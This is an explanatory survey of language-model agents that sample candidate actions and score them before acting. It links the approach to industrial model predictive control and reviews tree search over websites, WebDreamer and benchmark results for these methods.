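# Language-model agents that sample candidate actions and score them before acting

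## How sample-and-score planning works

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as clicks, keystrokes or terminal commands, and receives the results as text or screenshots. In the simplest kind, called a reactive agent, the model generates one action and the program executes it. In a sample-and-score agent, a language model called the proposer generates several candidate actions or short plans at every step. A second component scores them, and the program executes the best one, then repeats the process with the new results. Researchers have built such agents for websites, software repositories, text-based household simulations and visual tasks. Oil refineries have used a version of this procedure, called model predictive control (MPC), since the 1970s.

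### A hotel cancellation

In a made-up example, a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking for 12 March without paying a fee, and the browser shows a list of the user's trips. The proposer returns three candidate actions. A world model, here a language model prompted to predict the next page, predicts the page each action would lead to. A judge, which is an off-the-shelf language model with a scoring prompt, then rates each predicted page from 0 to 1.

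| Candidate | Predicted outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open the March booking | A details page with the cancellation terms and a cancel button | 0.7 |
| Click "Cancel" next to the booking in the list | Immediate cancellation, fee unknown | 0.4 |
| Open the help chat | A chat window and a wait for staff | 0.2 |

The program opens the booking. The real page is worse than the predicted one, because free cancellation ended yesterday and pressing the cancel button now costs 40 euros. Guests can use a small link to ask the hotel for a waiver. The agent drops its earlier candidates and generates new ones from this page. Pressing the button scores 0.3, following the link 0.8, and going back to the list 0.1, so the program follows the link. An agent that had committed from the start to "open the booking, press cancel, confirm" would have incurred the 40 euro charge for the user.

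The example also shows why an agent might predict an outcome before it acts, since the back button can't undo a cancellation. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that a single shopping site contains many such actions, including placing an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings.

### What a score estimates

The 0.7 in the table needs a meaning. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, define the task for coding agents in terms that fit the hotel case equally well. The environment has a true state that the agent cannot see, such as the contents of the hotel's database. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$. All it has to go on is the history of observations and actions so far,

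$$s_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t),$$

and this history serves as the agent's state. A policy $\pi$, in practice a language model and its prompt, assigns probabilities to the possible next actions $a_t$. The environment changes and returns $o_{t+1}$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when a check of the result gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the reward to expect if the agent continues from $s$ with policy $\pi$. The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now, whether or not $\pi$ would have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ from then on. One equation ties them together:

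$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes late success worth less than early success. With $\gamma$ at 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, both values are probabilities of success. The judge's 0.7 is then a rough estimate of $Q$, the probability that the task succeeds if the agent opens the booking and then carries on as usual.

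$Q^\pi$ assumes that the agent follows its usual policy $\pi$ after the action, so the same click can have a high value for a strong model and a low value for one that can't navigate the next page. A critic, a model trained to predict these values from past attempts, estimates how well the agents that made those attempts tend to do after each action. If its estimates are right, an agent that picks the highest-valued action at each step does at least as well as the policy it started from, a result known in reinforcement learning as policy improvement.

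### The loop from process control

Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe MPC as a class of algorithms that use an explicit process model to predict how a plant will respond. At each control interval, the controller computes the sequence of future adjustments, to flow rates for instance, that gives the best predicted behaviour over a limited number of steps, called the horizon, $H$. The controller sends only the first adjustment to the plant, then takes new measurements and solves the entire problem again.

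Several people developed the idea independently. Lee and Markus described the procedure of measuring, optimising, applying and repeating in a 1967 textbook. Skogestad (2025), a process-control researcher at the Norwegian university NTNU, traces online moving-horizon optimisation by computer to Charlie Cutler's 1969 PhD proposal. Shell began using its version in 1973. That same year, Jacques Richalet developed a similar software package in France, probably without knowing of Cutler's work.

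Refineries had a practical reason to use MPC, because the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several limits meet, and a controller has to work close to those limits without crossing them. The optimal-control theory of the 1960s generally left such constraints out. MPC included them in the optimisation problem, so the optimiser could predict a violation several steps ahead. Rawlings, in *MPC*, reproduces Qin and Badgwell's count of 4,542 industrial applications, of which 1,985 were in refining.

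Shell's controller scored a sequence of moves by how closely the predicted output tracked its target, with a penalty for large adjustments. Later work on learned controllers uses a more general score, and it is the one that matters for language agents:

$$\text{score}(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^i\,\hat r_{t+i}+\gamma^H\,\hat V(\hat s_{t+H}).$$

The hats mark predictions. The sum adds up the rewards that the model predicts over the next $H$ steps, and the last term, the terminal value, estimates the rewards after that. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, explain that a planner needs the terminal value because an optimiser that counts only the rewards inside its horizon is myopic. In their example of a running humanoid robot, a few steps of simulation help to get the joint movements right, while the long-term value estimate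 can guide the direction of the run. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) makes the same case, calling MPC "ultimately a local method" without a value function to bring in information from beyond the horizon. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), on robot control, still scores imagined trajectories this way, averaging the estimates of two critics chosen at random from a group to get the terminal value.

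Language agents depend unusually heavily on the last term, the terminal value. A robot receives some reward at every instant, for speed or balance, but the hotel agent receives none until the booking is gone. Unless a simulated rollout reaches the end of the task within $H$ steps, every predicted reward in the sum is zero and the candidates are ranked by terminal value alone. That estimate can be crude. WebDreamer, the web agent of Gu and colleagues, averages several ratings of each simulated trajectory. Each rating is 1.0 if the task looks complete, which serves as a predicted reward, 0.5 if it looks on track, which stands in for a terminal value, and 0 if it looks wrong.

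*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) gives a theoretical basis for judging how much simulation adds. It starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the optimal value of one state to the optimal value of the next. If a planner knew these values exactly, optimising over a single step would already give the optimal action, and looking further ahead would gain nothing. Longer lookahead helps because the planner's estimates of the values at the end of the lookahead are wrong. For a language agent, predicting the next page is useful only if a judge can assess the predicted page more reliably than it can assess the action from the current page alone.

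Bertsekas also draws a parallel with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero's neural network can pick a move instantly, much as a reactive agent does, but it is too inaccurate to use alone. The program therefore searches many moves ahead and uses the network to evaluate the final positions. MPC applies the same design to a controlled system instead of a board game. The parallel is limited because AlphaZero searches using the exact rules of the game, while a web agent has to predict each page, and its errors accumulate with each prediction.

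### Special cases of the same score

The main designs for language agents differ in how they fill in the formula. The one that needs the least computation leaves out simulation. Hansen and colleagues write the terminal term as the value of an action, $\hat Q(\hat s_{t+H},a_{t+H})$, so if $H$ is zero, the score is just $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$. Zainullina and colleagues use this score in their coding agent. The policy samples $K$ candidate actions, a trained critic estimates $Q$ for each, and the agent executes the one with the highest estimate. The agent doesn't predict what the terminal will print, so any foresight has to come from the critic, which was trained on some 80,000 successful and failed attempts.

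When $H=1$, a world model predicts the next observation and a critic or judge scores the prediction, as in the hotel example. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, calls this pattern "propose–simulate–score". It also describes a variant that uses the world model as a gate. In this variant, the agent generates a single action in the usual way, the world model predicts the consequence, and a judge either lets the action through or sends it back for revision.

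In longer rollouts, the planner must also predict which action the agent would take on each predicted page. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) presents an early example, In-Context Policy Iteration (2023), as a classical algorithm rebuilt from language models. One model serves as the policy, another predicts transitions and a third predicts rewards. The system unrolls them for $H$ steps to estimate $Q$ and then takes the action with the highest estimate. It matched or outperformed tabular Q-learning on six problems with few states and actions, but these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on the open web.

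Simulating more steps takes more model calls. With three candidates, simulating one step takes three predictions and three scores. Simulating three steps takes nine predictions, six imagined actions and three scores, even without branching. If the agent tries several continuations at each predicted page, the number of calls grows exponentially with depth.

In the remaining design, the agent tries a candidate in the real environment, looks at the result, and goes back to try another. This needs no world model and makes no prediction errors, but the environment must allow the agent to return to an earlier state. Gu and colleagues compared the options on the three websites of VisualWebArena, a set of test sites that researchers host themselves and can therefore reset. On the classified-ads site, a reactive agent averaged 3.4 actions and 68 seconds per task, one-step simulation averaged 4.1 actions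 and 184 seconds, and tree search with real actions averaged 9.9 actions and 749 seconds. All three ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the times are out of date. A faster model would not remove the extra real actions, because they come from the search itself.

| Design | $H$ | What it needs | What it costs at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | none | A proposer | One generated action |
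| Critic on actions | 0 | A critic trained on past attempts | $K$ candidates and $K$ critic scores |
| One simulated step | 1 | A world model and a critic or judge | As above, plus $K$ predictions |
| Longer rollout | 2 or more | The same, plus a model to imagine later actions | About $K \times H$ predictions, more with branching |
| Search with real actions | real steps | An environment that can return to earlier states, and a critic or judge | Many real actions, resets and possible side effects |

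Zainullina and colleagues score actions without trying them because trying several actions from the same state requires a way to return to that state. Their agent works on software inside a Docker container, an isolated environment for running programs. They call this environment non-serializable, meaning that nobody can reliably save it at an arbitrary moment and restore it later. Tools for freezing a container do not dependably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes. Replaying all earlier actions in a fresh container is slow, because it repeats every compilation and test run, and it may produce a different state, because timing and process scheduling vary.

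### Choosing at every step, or among finished attempts

All of these designs choose while the task is still running. In best-of-N, a policy instead makes $N$ complete attempts, each from a fresh start, and the selector chooses once among the finished results. This is easier in one respect, because $Q$ equals the reward at the final action. The critic only has to judge whether the finished work is correct and doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next.

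An agent can select among candidate actions at each step, among complete attempts at the end, or both. Zainullina and colleagues note that if an agent gets 80 per cent of its decisions right and cannot recover from mistakes, its chance of completing $T$ steps is $0.8^T$, which is 11 per cent for ten steps. If a selector at each step raises the 80 per cent to 90, the chance of completing the task rises to 35 per cent. If the agent instead makes ten independent attempts without that selector, the chance that at least one succeeds is 68 per cent, but the agent benefits only if a selector can identify a successful attempt. With both methods, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is close to 99 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not predictions, because real agents recover from some mistakes, their attempts are not independent and no selector is perfect. The methods add to each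 other because selection at each step makes every attempt more likely to succeed, while selection at the end takes advantage of the remaining chance variation between attempts.

In experiments, scoring candidates at each step and choosing among finished attempts worked better together than either did alone. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-72B solved 22.8 per cent. Scoring candidates at each step raised this to 32.4 per cent, choosing among ten finished attempts raised it to 37.6, and doing both raised it to 44.1. With GPT-4o as the policy, the success rate rose from 22 per cent to 29.2 with choice at each step, 34 with choice among five attempts, and 40 with both. The sample is small, and the absolute scores of these 2024 models don't indicate how current models would perform. However,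 combining the methods helped with two quite different policies.

The two methods also differ in cost. Sampling $K$ actions multiplies the text that the model writes, but most of the cost of a long agent run comes from the text it reads, and the candidates share one history. Running $N$ attempts multiplies both the reading and the writing. The attempts can run in parallel, so the user need not wait much longer if enough machines are available.

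Best-of-N requires that unsuccessful attempts do no harm. Each coding attempt ends in a proposed change to the code, so the developer can discard nine and keep the tenth. An agent cancelling a hotel booking can't make ten attempts and keep the best, because each attempt can change the actual booking. When a task changes the world as it proceeds, the agent can only select among candidate actions before taking each one.

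### Where language agents depart from classical control

A refinery controller's actions are numbers, so a numerical optimiser can nudge a flow rate up or down and follow the improvement. Robot planners like that of Hansen and colleagues can blend their best action sequences, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. A language-model agent can do neither when its actions are text, because there is no midpoint between "open the March booking" and "open the help chat". It can only take the best candidate the proposer offers, so if all the candidates are bad, even a perfect critic will pick a bad action.

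The agent can choose only from the actions its proposer generates, so the proposer limits how well it can perform. If the proposer generates the right action 30 per cent of the time, five independent samples will include it at least once in 83 per cent of cases, and repeats among the samples lower that figure. Agent builders therefore try to improve the list of candidates. WebDreamer samples candidates and then has a language model remove the irrelevant ones, because some pages offer fewer sensible actions than others. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) uses one language-model call to analyse the situation and a second to list the candidates, one atomic action per line. If the target of an operation is uncertain, the second prompt asks for a separate candidate for each plausible target. For a user with two bookings in March, the list would include a candidate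 for each booking, whereas independent sampling might return the same booking five times.

Language agents also lack a ready-made model of how actions change their environment. Process engineers fit such models to data from tests on the plant, but a language agent usually has to base its predictions on what a language model has learned about websites or programs in general. Li and colleagues define a text world model as a function from a state and an action to a description of the next state, and they list what makes this function hard to learn and check. States have no fixed vocabulary. Judging whether a transition is plausible can require background knowledge, such as how hotels treat late cancellations. Several different descriptions of the next page are often acceptable, so there is no single right answer to measure errors against. Where the rules are fixed, as in a game, a language model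 can write a simulator in code for the planner to run, but the open web has no fixed set of rules.

For a refinery controller, an engineer writes down the objective and the constraints, such as a pressure limit, and the optimiser works within them. A web agent has only a plain-language instruction and a success check that comes after the last step, if at all, so it relies on a critic or judge to score candidate actions. Those scores contain errors, and a program that always takes the highest score will tend to choose candidates whose scores are too high, a problem known as model exploitation. Constraints suffer most because a requirement such as "without paying a fee" is only a phrase in the prompt. Unless someone adds a separate safeguard, only the judge's interpretation of that phrase keeps the program from pressing the 40-euro button.

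## Tree search over live web pages

In tree search with real actions, an agent tries candidate actions on the website itself instead of predicting their results. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built such an agent, which they describe as the first to show that tree search helps on realistic websites. The agent scores up to 20 pages before it chooses a path. The researchers ran it on resettable copies of websites.

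### Two precursors from 2023

Both precursors use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method that the Go program AlphaGo used to look ahead. MCTS builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. In each round, it moves down the tree to a promising node, adds new actions there, follows one until the task ends, and uses the result to update the value of every node along the path.

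Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, ran this procedure entirely inside one language model. Their system, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), prompts the model to propose an action, then prompts the same model to predict the resulting state. They tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking up to five blocks. Each move earns a reward that combines the probability the model gave to the move with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets. With 20 rounds of search, the open model LLaMA-33B solved all the two-step puzzles, 88 per cent of the four-step ones and 42 per cent of the six-step ones. When the same model wrote out a plan without searching, it solved 17, 2 and 0 per cent. Blocksworld suits the method because the legal moves follow from fixed rules and a program can compare each predicted state with the goal. Grade-school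 maths problems have neither advantage, and RAP scored 48.6 per cent on them, against 46.8 for a majority vote among ten ordinary answers.

RAP works only where the model can predict the next state. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, removed that condition by executing each candidate in the environment and scoring it after seeing the response. Their system, LATS, decides where to grow the tree by moving at each level to the child state $s$ with the highest value of

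$$UCT(s)=V(s)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the current estimate of the state's value, $N(s)$ counts the visits to $s$, $N(p)$ counts the visits to its parent, and $w$ sets the weight of exploration. The square root is large for a state that the search has rarely visited, so the search returns to a page with a poor first score after it has visited the page's siblings many times. The first estimate of $V$ combines a language model's score with a bonus for actions that the proposer sampled repeatedly. When an attempt ends, LATS averages its reward into the values along the path. After a failed attempt, the model also writes a note on what went wrong, which it reads in later attempts. On 50 shopping instructions from WebShop, a simulated online shop, LATS with GPT-3.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time. A reactive agent succeeded 28 per cent of the time, and taking the best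 of 30 reactive attempts raised this to 32 per cent, only three tasks fewer than LATS.

In WebShop, LATS can buy the wrong item, receive the result, and then go back and try again, so it gets real feedback on finished attempts while it is still searching. Koh and colleagues had no such signal on their websites and had to rely on a judge throughout.

### How the agent searches

Koh and colleagues use best-first search, which always continues from the most promising page found so far. The search keeps a frontier, a list of pages that it has discovered but not yet scored, in order of priority. It begins at the agent's current page and repeats these steps:

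1. The program takes the page with the highest priority from the frontier and returns to it.
2. A judge, GPT-4o in the main experiments, scores the page. It reads the user's instruction, recent screenshots, the actions so far and the page's address. It then rates the task as complete, on track or failing, with the same three scores that WebDreamer later used. The program asks 20 times and averages the answers.
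3. If the score is the highest so far, the program records this page as the best. It stops searching if the score passes a set threshold or if it has scored 20 pages.
4. Otherwise, unless the page already lies at the maximum depth of five, the proposer generates 20 outputs. The program counts how often each action appears and keeps the five most frequent as candidates.
5. The program executes each candidate on the website and adds the page it leads to to the frontier.

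When the search stops, the agent goes to the best page it found and starts a new search there with an empty frontier. It can take at most five actions in the whole task, not counting actions it tries and abandons while searching.

A new page enters the frontier with its parent's score, because scoring every page on arrival would require more slow trips back and forth. The five pages reached from a promising page therefore have the same priority at first, and the search can identify a dead end among them only when it returns to score that page. The search also has a budget of only 20 scored pages, while a tree with five branches at each of five levels has 3,905 pages below the starting page.

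Koh's agent may follow several actions in a row to reach the best page before it searches again. It has already visited every page on the path, so it knows where each action leads if the website responds the same way each time. A refinery controller, by contrast, executes only its first move because its later moves rely on predictions.

In one shopping task, the user wants two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand on a comparison list. The reactive agent added the first item, returned to the home page and failed to find the second. The search agent also added the first item, then tried several continuations and found the second through a new search query. The search can succeed without high scores from the judge. In another task, it used up its budget with a best score of only 0.68, but the path it had chosen was correct.

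### Results on the test websites

The main tests covered all 910 tasks in VisualWebArena, where many instructions refer to images, and all 812 tasks in WebArena. WebArena is a related benchmark with five self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Humans complete 89 per cent of VisualWebArena tasks and 78 per cent of WebArena tasks.

| Benchmark | Proposer | Judge | Success without search | Success with search |
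|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 7.6% | 13.5% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 10.1% |

Search helped every combination of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 9.1 percentage points, for Llama-3-70B on VisualWebArena. Part of that gain came from using a stronger model to judge the pages, since it shrank to 5.9 points with the open model LLaVA as judge. Giving a reactive agent more actions did not match search. With up to 30 actions, a reactive GPT-4o agent reached 19.8 per cent on VisualWebArena, well below the search agent, which was allowed five. Gu and colleagues later ran the same tree search on 233 human-verified VisualWebArena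 tasks and got a similar result, with 26.2 per cent for search and 17.6 per cent for their reactive agent.

These success rates come from 2024 models, and even then other improvements to web agents achieved more. AgentOccam, which improved how web pages are presented to the agent, reached 43.1 per cent on WebArena without tree search. Koh and colleagues reply that such improvements could be combined with search, but their experiments used simple agents and don't show how much search would add to a stronger one.

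Experiments on 200 VisualWebArena tasks tested which parts of the search produced the gain. The reactive agent solved 24.5 per cent of the tasks and the full search solved 37 per cent. A search limited to five pages solved 32 per cent, as did a search one action deep that tried five candidates. With three candidates, the one-action search solved 26 per cent. More than half of the gain therefore came from trying five actions and looking at the pages they led to. Searching two actions deep raised the success rate to 35 per cent, three to 35.5 and five to 37. The difference between depths of two and five was four tasks.

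The judge mattered about as much as the size of the tree. The agent solved 28.5 per cent of tasks when GPT-4o scored each page once, 32.5 per cent when it averaged five scores, and 37 per cent when it averaged 20. Replacing the judge with the benchmark's own success check raised the figure to 43.5 per cent, even though this check returns only 0 or 1, with no credit for partial progress. LATS also depends on its judge. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, its share of exactly correct answers fell from 0.63 to 0.37 without the language model's score, but only to 0.58 without the written notes on failures.

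Search brought the largest relative improvement on medium-length tasks, which take a person four to nine actions. Success on these rose from 12.7 to 22.2 per cent. On tasks of ten or more actions, it rose from 10.2 to 14.9 per cent. The agent could take only five actions, so it could not complete many of these longer tasks.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Five months before Koh's paper, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) questioned whether language models judge well enough to guide a tree search, in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* They compared tree search with best-of-N, which they call re-ranking, and with iterative correction, in which the model revises a complete answer over several rounds. The tasks were to turn questions into SQL queries and to solve grade-school maths problems with short Python programs. CodeLlama-13B wrote the candidates in every experiment, so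 only the judge and the planning method changed.

The central experiment used an artificial judge whose accuracy the researchers could set. The judge used the correct result to compute a true score $s$ for each candidate, then returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as $\tau$ rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at every setting up to 0.8, then improved sharply and began to beat them at 0.9. With a perfect judge, tree search solved 76.2 per cent of the questions in Spider, an SQL benchmark, against 71 per cent for re-ranking. On Bird, a harder benchmark, the scores were 29.3 and 27 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance.

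Tree search needs a more accurate judge than re-ranking does because it uses the scores to decide what to write next. If the judge overrates a wrong answer during re-ranking, the correct one is still among the candidates, but if it overrates the first lines of a wrong program during tree search, the search keeps extending that program and may never write the correct one. Chen and colleagues examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 17, the judge had given a wrong program the higher score, and in the other 11, the search had ended before it found a correct program.

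They then replaced the artificial judge with real ones. Shown one correct and one incorrect query, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76 per cent of the time. Judges became much more accurate when the researchers ran each query, rejected those that crashed and showed the judge the output of the rest. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on Spider, for example, rose from 67 to 90 per cent. Even with this judge, tree search solved 66 per cent of the questions, while re-ranking solved 67 per cent. With the best judge, a fine-tuned CodeLlama, re-ranking solved 70.3 per cent and tree search 67.5 per cent. An accuracy of 90 per cent on fixed pairs isn't the same as $\tau=0.9$, and it doesn't guarantee that a judge will score the new candidates a search produces equally well.

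Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods, mainly because it completed each partial program several times to score it. On Bird, with the fine-tuned judge, the average question took 266 seconds with tree search and 16 with re-ranking. The researchers considered scoring the partial programs directly, which would have been faster, but the language models did this poorly in a preliminary study.

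Koh and colleagues got the opposite result on websites. They let GPT-4o make several complete attempts at each of their 200 tasks and had the same judge pick one. Success levelled off at 30 per cent after about seven attempts. Tree search reached 32 per cent with a budget of five, which takes about as much computation as five attempts. Their judge had an advantage over most of Chen's because it saw the real page that an action led to and averaged 20 opinions. Re-ranking may also be weaker on websites because agents often fail to recover from a wrong turn, so extra attempts add few successes. Citing Chen's work, Koh and colleagues accept that search needs a more accurate judge than re-ranking does, and they gave theirs more detailed instructions on what counts as success or failure.

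Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the link between a critic's accuracy and the value of search, though most of the experiments concern mathematics and code. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested process reward models, which are critics trained to score each step of a solution. Tree search used more compute than best-of-N and did no better. The language model often produced a correct solution that the critic did not rank first, and the critic's scores became less reliable further into a solution. Among the tree methods, a version of MCTS that used only the scores of finished solutions had the best average rank. The methods that relied most on intermediate scores did significantly worse than best-of-N.

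In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) offer a theoretical explanation for the poor results of 2025, based on model exploitation. They show that when scores are noisy, a partial solution with no chance of success becomes more likely to receive a very high score as the reasoning gets deeper. Their method chooses candidates that still score well under the worst of a range of plausible scoring errors. It needs no training and improved critic-guided search by 17 to 35 per cent on average. In 14 of 16 settings it also beat the methods they compared it with, including ones that score only finished answers, so the poor results may partly reflect how the searches used their scores.

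Backtracking can also help when the scores are accurate. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), CodeLlama wrote test cases for programs while a trained critic checked the partial text and made the model backtrack after a mistake. This critic was nearly as useful as a perfect one, and the method was more accurate for the computation it used than choosing the best of several candidates for each line. Allowing more backtracking sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because each unnecessary rewrite could introduce a new mistake. For agents that use software tools, *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that search depends on accurate scores for individual steps, and introduces a benchmark of how well critics score them.

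### Going back to an earlier page

Even an accurate judge is of limited use if the agent can't return to the page that scored highest. Koh's program stores the sequence of actions that leads to each page, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text typed into a form. To revisit a page, the program resets the website to its initial state and repeats the sequence. Visiting five pages that each lie four actions from the home page takes five resets and 20 actions. These repetitions help explain why tree search took about ten times as long as a reactive agent in Gu's timings.

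Replay also assumes that the website responds the same way to the same actions. The test sites meet this condition because nobody else uses them and a reset restores their data. On a public site, another customer can buy the last item between visits, and a visitor can't reset the shop's database. Gu and colleagues could therefore compare their agent with tree search only on VisualWebArena, and left tree search out of their tests on real websites.

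Zhou and colleagues argue that in many language-model tasks, a program can return to an earlier step by pasting the text from that step back into the model's input. This works for a maths problem, where the text is the entire state. On a shopping site, it restores what the model has read but doesn't cancel an order the agent has placed. They acknowledge that their method, LATS, assumes the agent can return to earlier states, and that some environments don't allow this.

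Placing an order is one case where the search fails. The program executes all five candidates before the judge scores any of the resulting pages. If one candidate is "Place order", the shop has already accepted the order when the judge scores the confirmation page. On a test site, the program then resets everything and, if the confirmation page scored best, repeats the path and orders again. On a real site, the first order would remain, so the user could end up with two orders, or with one that the search had rejected.

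Koh and colleagues suggest that a classifier could predict which actions are destructive and keep the search from trying them, and that a developer who knows the site could put certain pages off limits. They also propose building such a constraint into the judge, but in their algorithm the judge receives a page only after the action that produced it, so the check would have to happen before the action. Blocking all destructive actions would prevent the agent from finishing tasks such as buying a product. They also suggest using tree search in domains where actions can always be undone, such as programming, although Zainullina's work shows that coding environments can be hard to restore too.

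*WebOperator* (2025) lets the search continue past an action that it can't undo. Before executing an action, the program estimates whether it is destructive. It treats scrolling, switching tabs and clicking buttons labelled "back", "search" or "refresh" as generally safe. It also checks the request that the browser sends, since POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change data on the server. After a destructive action, the program discards all earlier pages and makes the current one the root of a new search tree, so that the agent doesn't try to return to a state that no longer exists.

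## WebDreamer, a web agent that simulates actions first

WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues built at Ohio State University and Orby AI, asks a language model to describe what each candidate action would do, then executes the action whose description scores best. Tree search, by contrast, has to click "Place order" to find out what the button does. WebDreamer's approach relies on websites being predictable. Designers want visitors to know that a "Submit" button submits a form and that a product picture leads to a page about the product. A language model trained on much of the web may have learned these conventions well enough to act as a world model without further training.

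### One step of the agent

Gu and colleagues present their method as MPC. From the current observation $o$ and a set of candidates $A$, the agent chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \text{score}(\text{sim}(o,a)).$$

The function $\text{sim}$ predicts what would follow from an action over $H$ steps, and $\text{score}$ rates the prediction. GPT-4o fills every role in the original system, with a different prompt for each:

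1. The proposer reads the page, which on VisualWebArena is a screenshot with a number on every element the agent can use. It samples several possible actions.
2. A filter removes the candidates that are very unlikely to help. Its prompt tells the model not to look for a winner and to keep indirect actions that might pay off later. It must keep at least one.
3. The world model describes how each remaining candidate would change the page.
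4. If $H$ is greater than 1, another prompt proposes a follow-up action on the imagined page, and the world model predicts the result of that too.
5. The judge says whether the simulated steps complete the task and, if not, whether they are on the right track. The program turns the answer into 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages several answers.
6. The program executes the candidate with the highest average and starts again from the real page.

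The loop ends when the proposer decides to stop, the agent reaches its step limit, or the agent repeats an action more than three times.

In an example from the paper, the agent is on a shopping site and has three candidate actions: clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics", and typing "Disk" into a text box. For "Electronics", the world model predicts that three sub-categories will appear, including "Computers & Accessories". It then simulates clicking that sub-category and predicts the next page. This trajectory gets the highest score, so the agent clicks "Electronics" on the real site. The simulation is useful even if the exact sub-category names are wrong, as long as it correctly predicts that computer parts are under "Electronics" and not "Office Products".

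The world model describes only the changes because most of a page stays the same after a click. Predicting the new page's full HTML would take far more text, and the model could hallucinate any of the extra details. The judge also checks the world model's predictions. Its prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may be false and that an implausible prediction probably means failure.

The three-point scale makes the scores coarse. In the main experiments $H$ is 1, so until the last step almost every rating should be 0.5 or 0, and the average mostly measures how often the judge rates the action "on track". The average also hides disagreement. An action rated on track in every answer scores 0.5, and so does one rated complete in half the answers and wrong in the other half. If the second action is "Place order", half the ratings indicate that the user is about to buy the wrong thing.

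WebDreamer makes many model calls. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, reran the released code with three candidates per step, simulating each candidate three times and rating each simulation ten times. With $H=1$, that takes nine predictions and 90 ratings before the agent acts. With $H=2$, it takes 18 predictions, nine imagined actions and still 90 ratings.

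WebDreamer uses the same loop as MPC but doesn't search over whole sequences of actions. It compares candidate first actions, and each simulation then adds one imagined follow-up action at a time without trying alternatives. A good candidate can therefore lose to a worse one because the simulator imagined a poor continuation. Setting $H=1$ avoids this problem but removes most of the lookahead.

### Success rates

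The revised paper, which Gu and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, covers three sets of tasks. Two of them, Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live, use real websites. Mind2Web-Live has 104 tasks across 69 sites.

| Test set | Tasks | Reactive | WebDreamer | Gain in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 6.0 | ±7.3 |
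| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26% | 37% | 11 | ±13 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | 4.8 | ±11 |

These GPT-4o success rates are history. The margins in the last column are estimates of sampling error. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ tasks, they come from

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Under this formula, each test set's margin is larger than its gain, so no single set is enough to show that WebDreamer outperforms the reactive agent. The combined results are stronger evidence because the gain exceeds the margin. WebDreamer completed 118 of the 437 tasks and the reactive agent 88, a gain of 6.9 points with a margin of 5.6.

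The formula treats the two agents' results as independent, but both agents attempted the same tasks. If they tend to succeed on the same ones, the true uncertainty is smaller. On Online-Mind2Web, WebDreamer's gain of 11 tasks is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it failed no more than seven of the 26 tasks that the reactive agent completed. On Mind2Web-Live, its gain of five tasks can't be significant at that level, whichever tasks each agent completed. Even if WebDreamer completed every task the reactive agent did, plus five more, a five-to-nothing split would arise by chance one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time.

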